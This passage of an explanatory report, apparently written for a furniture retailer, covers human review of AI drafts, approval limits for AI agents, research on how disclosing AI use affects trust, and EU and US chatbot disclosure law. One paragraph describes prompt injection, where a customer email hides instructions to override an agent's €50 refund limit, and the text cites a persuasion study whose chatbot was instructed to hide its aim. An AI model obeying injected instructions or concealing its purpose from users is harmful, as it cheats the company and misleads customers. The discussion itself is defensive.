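A high approval rate alone isn't enough to tell a poor reviewer from a good tool. An employee who approves 98% of drafts unchanged may still be reading them. If 3% of the drafts contain errors, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and one who catches 60% of the errors and raises no false alarms would approve 98.2%.

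The EDPS discusses VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was. Resolving those doubts would require knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong and what the officers did in those cases.

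An approval rate is more informative when compared with a measured error rate. If careful sampling shows that 3% of drafts are wrong, an employee who has approved 1,000 in a row has missed about 30 errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that a reviewer who never overrides a system with known errors isn't reviewing, regardless of what is written in the process document. But an employee who rejects 3% of drafts isn't necessarily reviewing well, because they may be rejecting the wrong ones.

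The retailer could test this more directly by adding 20 drafts with known mistakes to the normal queue over a month and counting how many the employee stops. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way. Software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share an employee would catch. If the employee catches 12, the true share could be between about 36% and 81%. But if they catch none, the company has learned a lot. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including omissions, since obvious errors would make the employee look like a better reviewer than they are. It also seems fair to tell employees that such tests take place, though not when, and to use the results first to ask whether they have enough time and information.

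### Approval points for AI agents

A system that only writes drafts has little effect until a person uses its output. An AI agent can also plan a series of steps and carry them out with other software. For example, it might read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and email the customer. The company has to decide at which points the agent must stop and wait for a person.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* distinguishes between a person "in the loop", who approves each action, and one "on the loop", who sets limits in advance, watches the system and can stop it. With a person on the loop, the agent acts within those limits without approval, and staff check a sample of its actions afterwards. The limits should allow only actions that the company can reverse or whose harm it can contain. The agent needs approval before doing anything outside them.

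The retailer might let its agent refund up to €50 to the customer's original payment card, with a maximum of 20 refunds a day. The daily maximum would limit losses to €1,000 a day, whereas an error that repeated 500 times overnight could otherwise cost €25,000. The agent could grant refunds but not refuse them, so an employee would handle every case that might go against a customer. Deleting records, changing a customer's address and paying to a new account would also need approval. Only a named manager should be able to change the limits.

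Another reason for firm limits is that some of the agent's input comes from strangers. A customer, or someone posing as one, could send an email containing hidden instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Such an email might override an instruction in the agent's prompt not to exceed €50, so the payment software should enforce the limits itself.

Experienced users already aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use agents at work. The developers set restrictions before starting, planned the work with the agent, watched it in real time and reviewed the result afterwards. Some treated a passed software test as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky because code can pass its tests and still be broken. Employees who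 supervise an agent that answers customers have few comparable tools for checking its work.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so the sample is narrow. They were also frequent users who understood the technology unusually well. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other people to have more trouble with the same tasks.

### Is it worth having a person approve everything?

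Some authorities favour having a person approve every output, at least in their own offices. Spain's data protection authority, for example, requires its staff to review all AI-generated content. There is a good argument for this. Only a check before an output takes effect can prevent the harm, and checking every output gives everyone affected the same protection. The rule is also simple enough for staff to remember and customers to understand.

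Critics answer that this protection may not work in practice. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems, because people cannot supervise them as well as the rules assume. The EDPS likewise warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect people to catch defects. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. IBM relied on doctors to notice the errors, but many lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

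Madeleine Elish objects that the reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", a term taken from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) summarises the idea as taking responsibility without keeping meaningful control. An employee at the retailer who has to approve 60 drafts an hour could be in that position. When a wrong promise reaches a customer, the log will show who clicked "approve" but not who set the target. The EDPS wants organisations to examine the causes of a failure, including alerts, procedures and workload, before they blame the operator.

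Something similar happened in Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets prioritized volume over accuracy. The harm was far more serious than a wrong delivery date, but a sales team under pressure to answer quickly could also start skipping proper review.

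In Naito's formula, real review requires *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review each one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. The retailer's 2,000 drafts at two minutes each need about 67 hours a month. If its staff have only 40 hours, they can either check 1,200 drafts and leave 800 unread or spend 72 seconds on each, and management may still believe that somebody reviews everything.

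Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the volume keeps growing. Naito calculates that at 30% growth a year, doubling review capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review in fields such as patents and academic publishing, where anyone can submit work and errors can do severe harm. The retailer largely controls how many product descriptions it generates, so it can slow down or check fewer of them. It has less control over how many messages customers send, especially if they start using AI to write more of them.

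These critics' examples mostly show that oversight fails when reviewers have no time, authority or information, and a company can provide all three. Even the hurried online workers who checked AI-extracted emissions figures did much better than blind acceptance would have. It is also reasonable to argue that weak oversight matters less if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito rejects this argument for high-stakes fields, because the total number of serious failures can still grow with volume. The argument is much stronger for delivery queries. If the tool gives fewer wrong dates than employees did, few customers would benefit from having a tired person approve each answer.

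*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes overseeing the process as a whole as an alternative to individual approval. Someone must decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for the results and be able to stop it, but none of this requires approving each action. At the retailer, the head of customer service could decide which messages the tool may answer, examine the monthly sample and switch the tool off if errors increase. This manager has more power to fix the cause of an error than an employee who reviews individual drafts. This kind of oversight can also become a formality if the manager never examines the sample.

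*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also claims that approving actions one by one at high volume catches fewer errors than checking a sample of actions from a system with well-chosen limits. This is plausible, but it rests on research about inattention, not a direct comparison. Sampling can't stop an error in an email that has already gone out, so it has to compensate by leading to improvements in the tool. How often that happens probably varies a lot between companies.

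A randomised trial could settle much of the dispute for a particular use. A company would assign drafts at random to full approval, to review of flagged cases plus a sample, or to no review. Auditors who didn't know which group a reply came from would then count the errors that reached customers. The company would also need to record the time spent and weigh it against the errors, because speed alone can mislead. In one experiment that Lijo re-examines, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes over a difficult task and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. Using the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

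The retailer could run a small version itself, sending 1,000 replies with full review and 1,000 without. If review cut the error rate from 3% to 1.2%, the trial would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. But auditing all 2,000 replies at six minutes each would take 200 hours and cost €6,000, several times what review could save in a month. A software vendor with hundreds of customers could much more easily afford such a trial, and a buyer can ask whether it has run one.

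## How do people react when they are told that AI was used?

A company that discloses its use of AI can lose trust even if it checked the output carefully. Researchers have measured several reactions that are easy to confuse. People may think less of the sender or the text, and they may react worse if they learn about the AI from someone other than the sender. They may also get better or worse at judging when to rely on the output. The evidence is strongest on trust in the sender and weakest on whether disclosure helps people rely on AI to the right degree.

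### Trust in the sender

The best-known evidence comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants put less trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These figures measure reported trust, so they don't show how many clients would leave.

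The effect also appeared among legal analysts and hiring managers, and for tasks as ordinary as routine emails, according to *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, the researchers' own summary for the Mexican business school EGADE. The effect appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

In a smaller follow-up on why disclosure affects trust, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. One group was told that the director had drafted it using ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 among those told about ChatGPT and 2.81 among the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.87 standard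 deviations, though a replication found the same pattern.

Participants who knew the director had used ChatGPT saw the director as less committed and less authentic, and the way of working as less typical. If these impressions explain the loss of trust, that loss should shrink as AI use becomes normal. It should also be smaller for messages that nobody expects to take much personal effort, such as a note about a late sofa, than for a dismissal letter.

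Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, compared reactions to different kinds of writing. They had 261 people in Japan rate the writer of a text, told them what percentage of it AI had written or edited, and asked them to rate the writer again. The higher the percentage, the more the ratings fell. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability fell more for personal letters than for descriptive texts such as an equipment tutorial, but ratings of competence fell less. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after hearing that AI had contributed just 10% of it.

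Asking people to rate the same author before and after they learn that AI was used probably encourages them to change their rating, so the size of these drops is less reliable than the differences between kinds of text. The furniture retailer's apology for a ruined delivery would resemble the personal letters, and a reply listing a wardrobe's dimensions would resemble the tutorial.

### Purchases and clicks

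The largest commercial loss from disclosure appeared in a field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When the chatbot didn't reveal what it was, it sold as much as proficient employees did. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by 79.7%.

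In sales calls, customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although customers who did not know were talking to the same chatbot. Because the calls were unsolicited and were made years before most people had used a generative chatbot, the result is a poor guide to how customers react when they open a website chat to ask about delivery.

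A later field experiment found a much smaller loss. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* studied 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a truck-sharing platform's automated dispatcher. Disclosure at the start reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. The calls were about work, so the drivers had a practical reason to listen. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech improved the results even when it disclosed its identity. A company considering this approach should consider whether the filler words would make customers forget the disclosure. Schanke, Burtch and Ray found no evidence that disclosure affected trust when people decided whether to play an investment game with an AI voice agent.

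Disclosing AI use can also reduce clicks on advertisements. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports on a 2026 paper by Patil and Rice, who analysed eight studies that included data from Meta. Disclosure lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, so an advertisement that 5% of viewers normally click would lose nearly half its clicks. Viewers took the disclosure as a sign of low effort and a low-quality product. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advertisement emphasised machine-driven efficiency, so the retailer would risk more by disclosing AI use in an advertisement for a hand-finished oak table than in one for flat-pack shelving.

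Other research on advertising is less negative. *LLM or Human?* cites an experiment in which people rated AI-made advertisements above human-made ones, although disclosure reduced that advantage. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites another in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects.

### Ratings of the same text

Researchers test whether a label changes people's opinion of the text itself by showing everyone the same words and changing only the stated author. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did this in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants (Dolan, 2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*). Participants gave poems and stories lower ratings when they believed that AI had written them. They still did so when asked to judge logic and coherence instead of artistic merit, or when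 they had first read about the impressive abilities of AI.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) measured a similar bias by swapping labels on literary passages. People chose the AI's version 47.8% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 61.5% when the label credited a human. AI models showed a larger bias, choosing it 29.8% and 64.1% of the time in the same two conditions. A company that uses one AI system to check another's drafts might therefore get a fairer review if it doesn't tell the checker who wrote them.

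The results for factual writing are milder than those for literature. In a systematic review of journalism studies, *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, most results on credibility showed no effect or one that depended on circumstances, and readers could still find a text credible when they doubted its producer. In *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blogs in eleven countries, participants did not distrust text that the researchers had told them was AI-generated. In an earlier experiment cited in *LLM or Human?*, readers' trust in the quality of the text did not vary, but they considered writers who had used AI less qualified and thought they had put in less effort.

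The retailer's product descriptions are closer to these factual texts than to poetry. An AI label would probably do little harm to their credibility, although customers might still think less of the company.

### Being found out

People who don't disclose their use of AI avoid losing trust only as long as nobody finds out. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell most when a third party exposed the use. The researchers conclude in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront may ultimately be the better policy.

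Whether it is better for the sender depends on the chance of discovery. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) offers a model of online creators that can make this precise. Suppose a reader values disclosed AI content at a fraction *f* of its full value. If the creator hides the AI and the platform detects it, the reader multiplies that reduced value by a second fraction, *k*, for the concealment. With a chance of detection *p*, hiding the AI then pays when:

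**p < (1 − f) / (1 − kf)**

If disclosing AI use reduces a message's value by 20% (*f* = 0.8), and being caught hiding it halves that reduced value (*k* = 0.5), the sender does better on average by hiding it as long as the chance of detection is below one in three. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sender who thinks only of a single message will often stay silent.

Even a small risk of exposure in each message adds up when a company sends many. Suppose each of the retailer's 2,000 monthly draft replies had a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing that AI wrote it, perhaps because an employee forgot to delete the tool's instructions. The chance of at least one slip in a month would be about 86%. A screenshot of one slip can damage trust in all the replies. Deloitte disclosed the use of AI in its Australian report only after the invented references were discovered.

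### Do people rely on AI more sensibly after disclosure?

A loss of trust isn't necessarily bad for the reader. If an AI-written answer is more likely to be wrong, the reader should trust it less. One viewer in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a small study of images on social media, said, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less." The study treats this reaction as a possibly appropriate result of disclosure, not a failure to persuade. A harder question is whether a label makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

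One experiment suggests that labeling posts as AI-generated can make people worse at telling true posts from false ones. The Debrief reports that 433 people rated the credibility of true and false posts on topics such as food safety and heart health. Some posts carried the warning "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI." The label made true posts less credible and often made false ones more credible. One experiment with eight posts can't establish that this happens generally, but it shows why a drop in average trust doesn't prove that people have become more discerning.

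Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the kind of notice that EU law now requires for many chatbots. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions, including one to hide that aim.

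| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone had practically no effect on persuasion or on how warmly participants felt towards the chatbot. Nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, so they hadn't overlooked it. It probably made little difference because participants knew without it that they had talked to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, including the group with no notice. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found much the same with written policy messages.

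This gives the retailer some reassurance that an honest notice on its chatbot would lose it little goodwill, but it is not proof, because participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation and a real customer can leave at once. The result also suggests that customers may gain more from learning what the chatbot has been instructed to do, such as promote extended warranties, than from learning that it is AI. However, participants who were told the campaign's aim judged its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

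Neither persuasion study directly measured whether people relied on the AI to the right degree, because changing someone's opinion is also different from leading them into error. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) came closer by recording whether 40 news readers checked an article's sources. Readers checked more often after either a short or a detailed disclosure, but only the detailed one lowered their trust. The result is tentative with so few readers, but it would be useful if it held up, because a customer who checks a chatbot's answer against the returns policy is better protected than one who only feels uneasy about the chatbot.

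### Does the effect shrink as AI becomes ordinary?

The broadest evidence suggests that people are becoming less averse to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average reaction to AI of −0.21 standard deviations, with averages of −0.42 for 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the later period, people no longer judged AI's competence more harshly, but their feelings and behaviour were still slightly negative. The studies differed so much that the overall average is a poor guide to how people react to any particular use.

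These experiments mostly concern reactions to AI itself, and the latest appeared in 2023, so they can't show whether people now forgive a colleague who admits to using ChatGPT. Raj and colleagues collected data over roughly two years and found that the penalty for creative writing persisted. Schilke and Reimann found that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use of it reduced the loss of trust, although a positive attitude to technology did. But Nakano and colleagues found that readers with more AI literacy were more tolerant, and in the 2019 sales experiment, people with earlier experience of AI reacted less negatively.

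The penalty for disclosing AI use has most likely faded fastest for chatbots, which people now expect to be machines. A message sent under an employee's name still implies that the employee wrote it. Repeating the same experiment every year would test this better than comparing experienced and inexperienced users, who may differ in many other ways.

### Wording, timing and repetition

Many companies hope that a phrase such as "drafted with AI and checked by a person" will avoid the penalty. Experiments with similar phrases gave mixed results:

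| Disclosure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI only proofread the text, or a person reviewed its output | Trust still fell | Ober |
| A person used AI as a tool to write the story | Readers judged it as harshly as a story by AI alone | Dolan |
| "Created with AI assistance and human supervision", compared with "fully AI-generated" | Viewers aged 18 to 30 trusted the first more | MediaCat |
| AI wrote or edited a stated share of the text | The larger the share, the greater the loss | Nakano and colleagues |

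Some of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Schilke and Reimann compared a gentle disclosure with no disclosure, whereas the advertising study compared a gentle disclosure with a blunt one. Both can be right if people react worse to a gentle disclosure than to none, but better than they do to "fully AI-generated". The results from Japan fit this explanation, but those for creative writing don't.

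The finding that careful wording doesn't remove the penalty is strong enough to plan with. It is also reasonable to state AI's role accurately, because an exaggerated label may reduce trust needlessly. In *More Than Saying "It's AI"*, Le, Khan and colleagues found that people liked an advertisement more when they felt it explained AI's role clearly. But people who already liked the advertisement may also have found its explanation clearer. The study was a small student pilot based on interviews, so it is too weak to support a particular phrase.

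The phrase "checked by a person" also has to be true. Customers who read it may check less themselves, so it can do harm if the employee merely clicked "approve".

In the 2019 experiment, disclosing the AI later in the call reduced the loss of sales. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that an AI label had stronger effects when it was shown before an advertisement. Late disclosure helps the seller because the customer has less chance to act on it. In any case, EU law generally requires a chatbot notice by the start of the conversation.

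**Stakes.** Labels don't significantly reduce people's enjoyment of light content such as funny videos, according to AlgoSoc, but they tend to make people rate news and political content as lower quality. In the 440 combined results, reactions to AI were somewhat worse for high-stakes tasks (−0.28) than for low-stakes ones (−0.17), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Schilke and Reimann expect higher stakes to increase the loss of trust but haven't yet tested this.

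People may stop noticing AI labels, just as some dismiss cookie banners unread, but there seems to be no direct test of this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who showed each participant a disclosure in a single conversation, warn that its effect may weaken as people get used to it. Schilke and Reimann, however, expect that a manager who used AI repeatedly would lose more trust. Both could happen if employees ignore the labels but remember that their manager never writes anything personally. Neither prediction is firm enough to determine how often a company should repeat a notice. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who had seen no label later said they remembered one, so asking customers whether they saw a notice is a poor way to test it.

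### Should a company disclose more than the law requires?

Companies and customers often have opposing interests in disclosure. In the 2019 experiment, the company lost most of its sales by disclosing, while customers gained the chance to decide whether they wanted to buy from a machine. Some may have missed a product that would have suited them, and others may have avoided a purchase they would have regretted. The sales figures can't show which was more common, so they don't show that disclosure harmed customers.

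The strongest argument for disclosure, which doesn't depend on such results, is that people have their own reasons for caring who wrote to them. One customer may want to double-check a machine's answer, another may want to speak to an employee, and a third may object to AI on principle. A company that hides the AI because customers would react badly takes away their choice of how to respond, for its own benefit. On this view, the loss of trust found in the experiments is a reason to disclose, because it shows that the information matters to people.

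Respecting people's choices doesn't require labeling every use of AI. If AI helps with nearly every email a company sends, a customer can't tell from "we use AI" whether it corrected a comma or wrote an answer that no employee has read. Focus groups cited in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* wanted more detail about substantive uses than a bare label provides. AlgoSoc also argues for replacing a single yes-or-no label with more contextual information.

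In *Unspectacular Feed*, 7 of 15 creators found it time-consuming to credit AI's role in their posts, and 8 said detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future. Still, 12 considered the requirement proportionate. When disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose their use of AI are at a disadvantage if their competitors don't, which is an argument for a common rule.

A sensible test for voluntary disclosure is whether the information could change what the recipient does. Recipients could act differently if they knew that no employee had read an answer about their refund, or that a language model had written most of a personal apology. For the apology, it may be better for a manager to write three sentences without AI than to look for a label that makes the AI-written version acceptable. Knowing that AI corrected the grammar of a delivery update would change very little,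 so a general statement on the retailer's website would be enough for customers who want to know.

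## What must customers be told when they deal with an AI system?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has generally required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people in the EU to make sure those people know they are dealing with a machine. Article 50(5) sets out when and how the notice must appear. Providers got no extra time for chatbots that were already running on that date.

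The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains its guidelines on Article 50, gives the fullest official explanation of the two provisions. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, formally as a draft. It last updated its page for the guidelines on 5 November, so a company that wants to quote them to a regulator should download the current version there.

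### Which systems deal directly with people?

Article 50(1) applies to AI systems intended for two-way exchanges with people. The European Commission considers one question and one answer enough, even if the system starts the exchange. If the furniture retailer's chatbot messages a customer to offer a new delivery date and can respond to the reply, the duty applies.

For the duty in Article 50(1) to apply, the customer must also be interacting directly with the AI system. When an employee properly reviews an AI draft and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee, so the duty doesn't apply. But it still applies if an employee is merely able to step in. If staff and the AI system take turns in the same chat window, customers need to know which messages come from the AI system.

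According to the Commission, Article 50(1) does not cover several tools on a shop's website: automatic translation, software that shows how a sofa would look in a customer's living room, and AI search that finds information without generating or changing any. That suggests Article 50(1) could cover a search box that writes its own answers, even if the company doesn't think of it as a chatbot.

### Who has to provide the notice?

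The provider is responsible for the notice because the notice has to be part of the system's design. The provider must make sure the notice reaches everyone who uses the system, whichever company deploys it. If a retailer rents a finished chatbot that a vendor sells under its own name, and uses it unmodified, the vendor is the one responsible.

The retailer is responsible for the notice if it builds a chatbot, or has one built, and puts it into service under its own name. This probably includes a chatbot its own developers make by connecting a general-purpose language model to the website. Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models underneath them, so the retailer can't assume the model's developer has dealt with the notice.

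If the retailer only renames a vendor's finished chatbot and loads its own returns policy, it is less clear who the provider is. The retailer should then act as if the duty were its own, because writing a notice takes a few minutes and a dispute with a regulator over who should have written it would take much longer. It should also ask the vendor to confirm in the contract that the notice works and that the retailer's own design won't hide it.

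### Why "it's obvious" rarely works

A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. This standard comes from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The European Commission wants providers to apply it by identifying the system's likely users, including people it isn't aimed at, and then asking whether an average member of that group would realise they are dealing with AI.

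The Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It accepts the exception for a coding assistant available only to professional developers, characters in a single-player video game and an internal assistant for properly trained staff. It rejects the exception for helpdesk chatbots that customers may mistake for a person, which can happen even to customers who know that chatbots exist.

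A shop's chatbot is open to anyone, including children, elderly people and people who know little about AI. The Commission doesn't allow a provider to rely on the exception if such people may use the system and would find it less obvious that they are dealing with AI.

A provider could challenge this reading by citing Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, in which nearly everyone recognised the chatbot as AI without a notice. A court also wouldn't have to follow the Commission. But the participants had agreed to take part in an online study, so their results are poor evidence of what a worried 80-year-old with a missing mattress would recognise. The provider also has to prove that it is obvious the customer is dealing with AI, which would cost far more than adding a sentence to the chat window.

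The only other exception is for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. It doesn't cover an AI hotline that a bank's customers use to report fraud.

### When and how the notice must appear

Under Article 50(5), people must get the information by their first interaction. The European Commission applies this to each person separately and expects a notice at least once at the start of each session, even for customers who have seen it before.

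The notice must be clear, which means that people can easily see and understand it, and distinguishable, which means that it stands apart from whatever surrounds it. Providers can otherwise choose its form, but the Commission considers some common choices insufficient on their own:

| Insufficient alone | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| A clause in the terms and conditions, a web address or a manual | Customers can easily miss it |
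| A machine-readable mark in the output | People can't see or hear it |
| The word "assistant", or a human-like picture | It could equally describe a person |
| "Services on this website use AI" | It doesn't identify which service |
| "This system uses LLMs" | It names a technology (large language models) without explaining that the customer is dealing with a machine |
| A distinctive tone on the telephone | It may help people recognise the system, but only alongside words |

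A company can still use any of these in addition, as long as they don't mislead customers. For example, its terms and conditions can explain the chatbot in more detail.

The notice must also meet any accessibility rules that apply to the service. A notice that exists only as a picture is useless to a blind customer whose software reads text aloud. Similarly, a notice in English isn't easy to understand for a customer who opens the chat in Polish. Where children may use the system, the Commission wants wording they can follow.

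**Reminders.** One prominent notice before the conversation is likely to be enough in most cases. The Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier contexts, such as:

- conversations with children, elderly people or others who may be vulnerable
- financial, insurance, legal or health advice
- complaints handling
- long conversations in which people may be distressed or form an emotional attachment

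A shop could overlook complaints handling. The retailer's chatbot probably needs to tell a customer only once that it is an AI when it gives the width of a bookcase, but it should repeat the notice if it starts taking details of a broken one. The Commission acknowledges that people can stop noticing reminders if there are too many. A small "AI" label that stays visible throughout the chat is a reasonable compromise, because it doesn't interrupt anyone.

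The provider must also design the system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. For example, if a customer writes "Thanks, hope you get to go home soon", the chatbot should explain that it is an AI system.

### What an AI agent must disclose

An AI agent can contact people who never chose to use it. If the retailer's agent emails a courier company to rebook a failed delivery, the European Commission expects the agent to disclose that it is an AI system and on whose behalf it is acting. The dispatcher who reads the email is entitled to this information despite representing a company.

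Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the person behind the agent is the Commission's interpretation, so a court could decide that the Act doesn't require this. Following the interpretation is still sensible, because a dispatcher who knows only that a request to change a delivery came from an AI can't tell whether the request is genuine.

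Even a company name is weak evidence of who sent a message, since anyone can type the retailer's name into an email. The Commission mentions that agents could use electronic credentials in the EU's existing and planned digital identity wallets to prove who they are and what they are authorised to do. Until such credentials are common, the dispatcher would be wise to confirm an unusual request with the retailer.

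A provider often can't predict whom an agent will interact with. In that case, the provider should design the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be interacting with a person. The agent should also remind its own user that it is an AI at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result, including when it relies on the output of other agents.

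The same rules help the retailer's staff. If a customer's shopping agent writes to ask for a discount on a dining table, the agent's provider should have designed it to tell the employee that it is an AI system and which customer it represents.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. If the retailer, with its 200 staff, had a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine would be €1.2 million. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated, so a small shop that forgot a label and quickly added it would probably pay far less than the maximum.

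National authorities can also require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes and cyber threats* (2026). A retailer could lose more money from having to switch off its chatbot in the week before Christmas than from a modest fine.

Anyone who believes a company has breached Article 50 can complain to the responsible authority, usually a national market surveillance authority. The EU's AI Office is responsible instead if the same company provides both the chatbot and its underlying model. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. By late August, no authority had announced a fine under Article 50.

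### What consumer law adds

EU consumer law can require a company to disclose AI even when Article 50 doesn't. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader must explain the main characteristics of a product or service before the customer is bound by a contract. The European Commission considers that AI may be one of those characteristics if it drives the service, as in a subscription chatbot or a virtual coach. This duty applies even if it is obvious that the service uses AI.

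The retailer's chatbot only helps to sell sofas, so AI isn't a characteristic of what the customer buys. That would change if the retailer offered a paid interior design service in which software, not a designer, produced the room plans. The retailer would have to make this clear before the customer paid, and a notice shown when the customer first opened the service would come too late.

The ban on misleading consumers applies to how a chatbot is presented as well as to what it tells customers. If the retailer gives a vendor's chatbot a woman's name, a photograph and an invented job title, the retailer is misleading its customers, even though the vendor may owe the notice under Article 50(1). This breaks the law if the pretence is likely to affect what customers decide. The same is true for the retailer's British customers.

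### Chatbot laws in the US and South Korea

No general federal law in the US requires every chatbot to identify itself. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deception, but DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains that this requires disclosure only when the chatbot is unexpected and likely to affect a consumer's choice. Several states have gone further:

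| State | When a business must disclose | How |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Consumers could be misled into thinking that the bot is a person | Clearly and conspicuously, at no fixed point |
| New Jersey | The bot is used to sell or advertise goods or property | Clearly and conspicuously, at the start |
| California | The business intends to deceive someone about the bot's identity and the content of its messages to encourage a transaction | Clearly and conspicuously |
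| Utah | The consumer clearly asks | In reply to the question |

California's older bot law is the hardest to enforce because it requires proof of this specific intent. Maine's law is much easier to enforce because nobody has to prove that a customer was misled or harmed. It took effect on 23 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). A breach counts as a violation of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act.

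Utah has a stricter rule for people in regulated professions, who must prominently disclose that they are using AI, without being asked, in higher-risk conversations such as those about health or legal services. For ordinary sales, Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes a safe harbour that protects a business from penalties if its chatbot clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it.

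**Newer laws.** In 2025 and 2026, twelve states passed laws that mostly target "companion" chatbots, which simulate a friendship or another lasting relationship. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Connecticut is one of those nine, but Wiley Connect says its law takes effect on 1 October 2026.

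Some of the definitions are much broader than the word "companion" suggests. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Chatbot Laws* that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation. Most of the twelve laws exempt customer service bots, but in Georgia and Washington a bot can lose the exemption if it sustains a relationship across several conversations or elicits emotional responses. A furniture retailer would therefore take an unnecessary risk if its chatbot remembered a customer's divorce and asked how the new flat feels.

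These laws also differ on how often the notice must appear. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island and Washington require it every three hours for all users during continued use. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) adds Iowa to that group. Several states require more frequent reminders for children.

The penalties vary even more:

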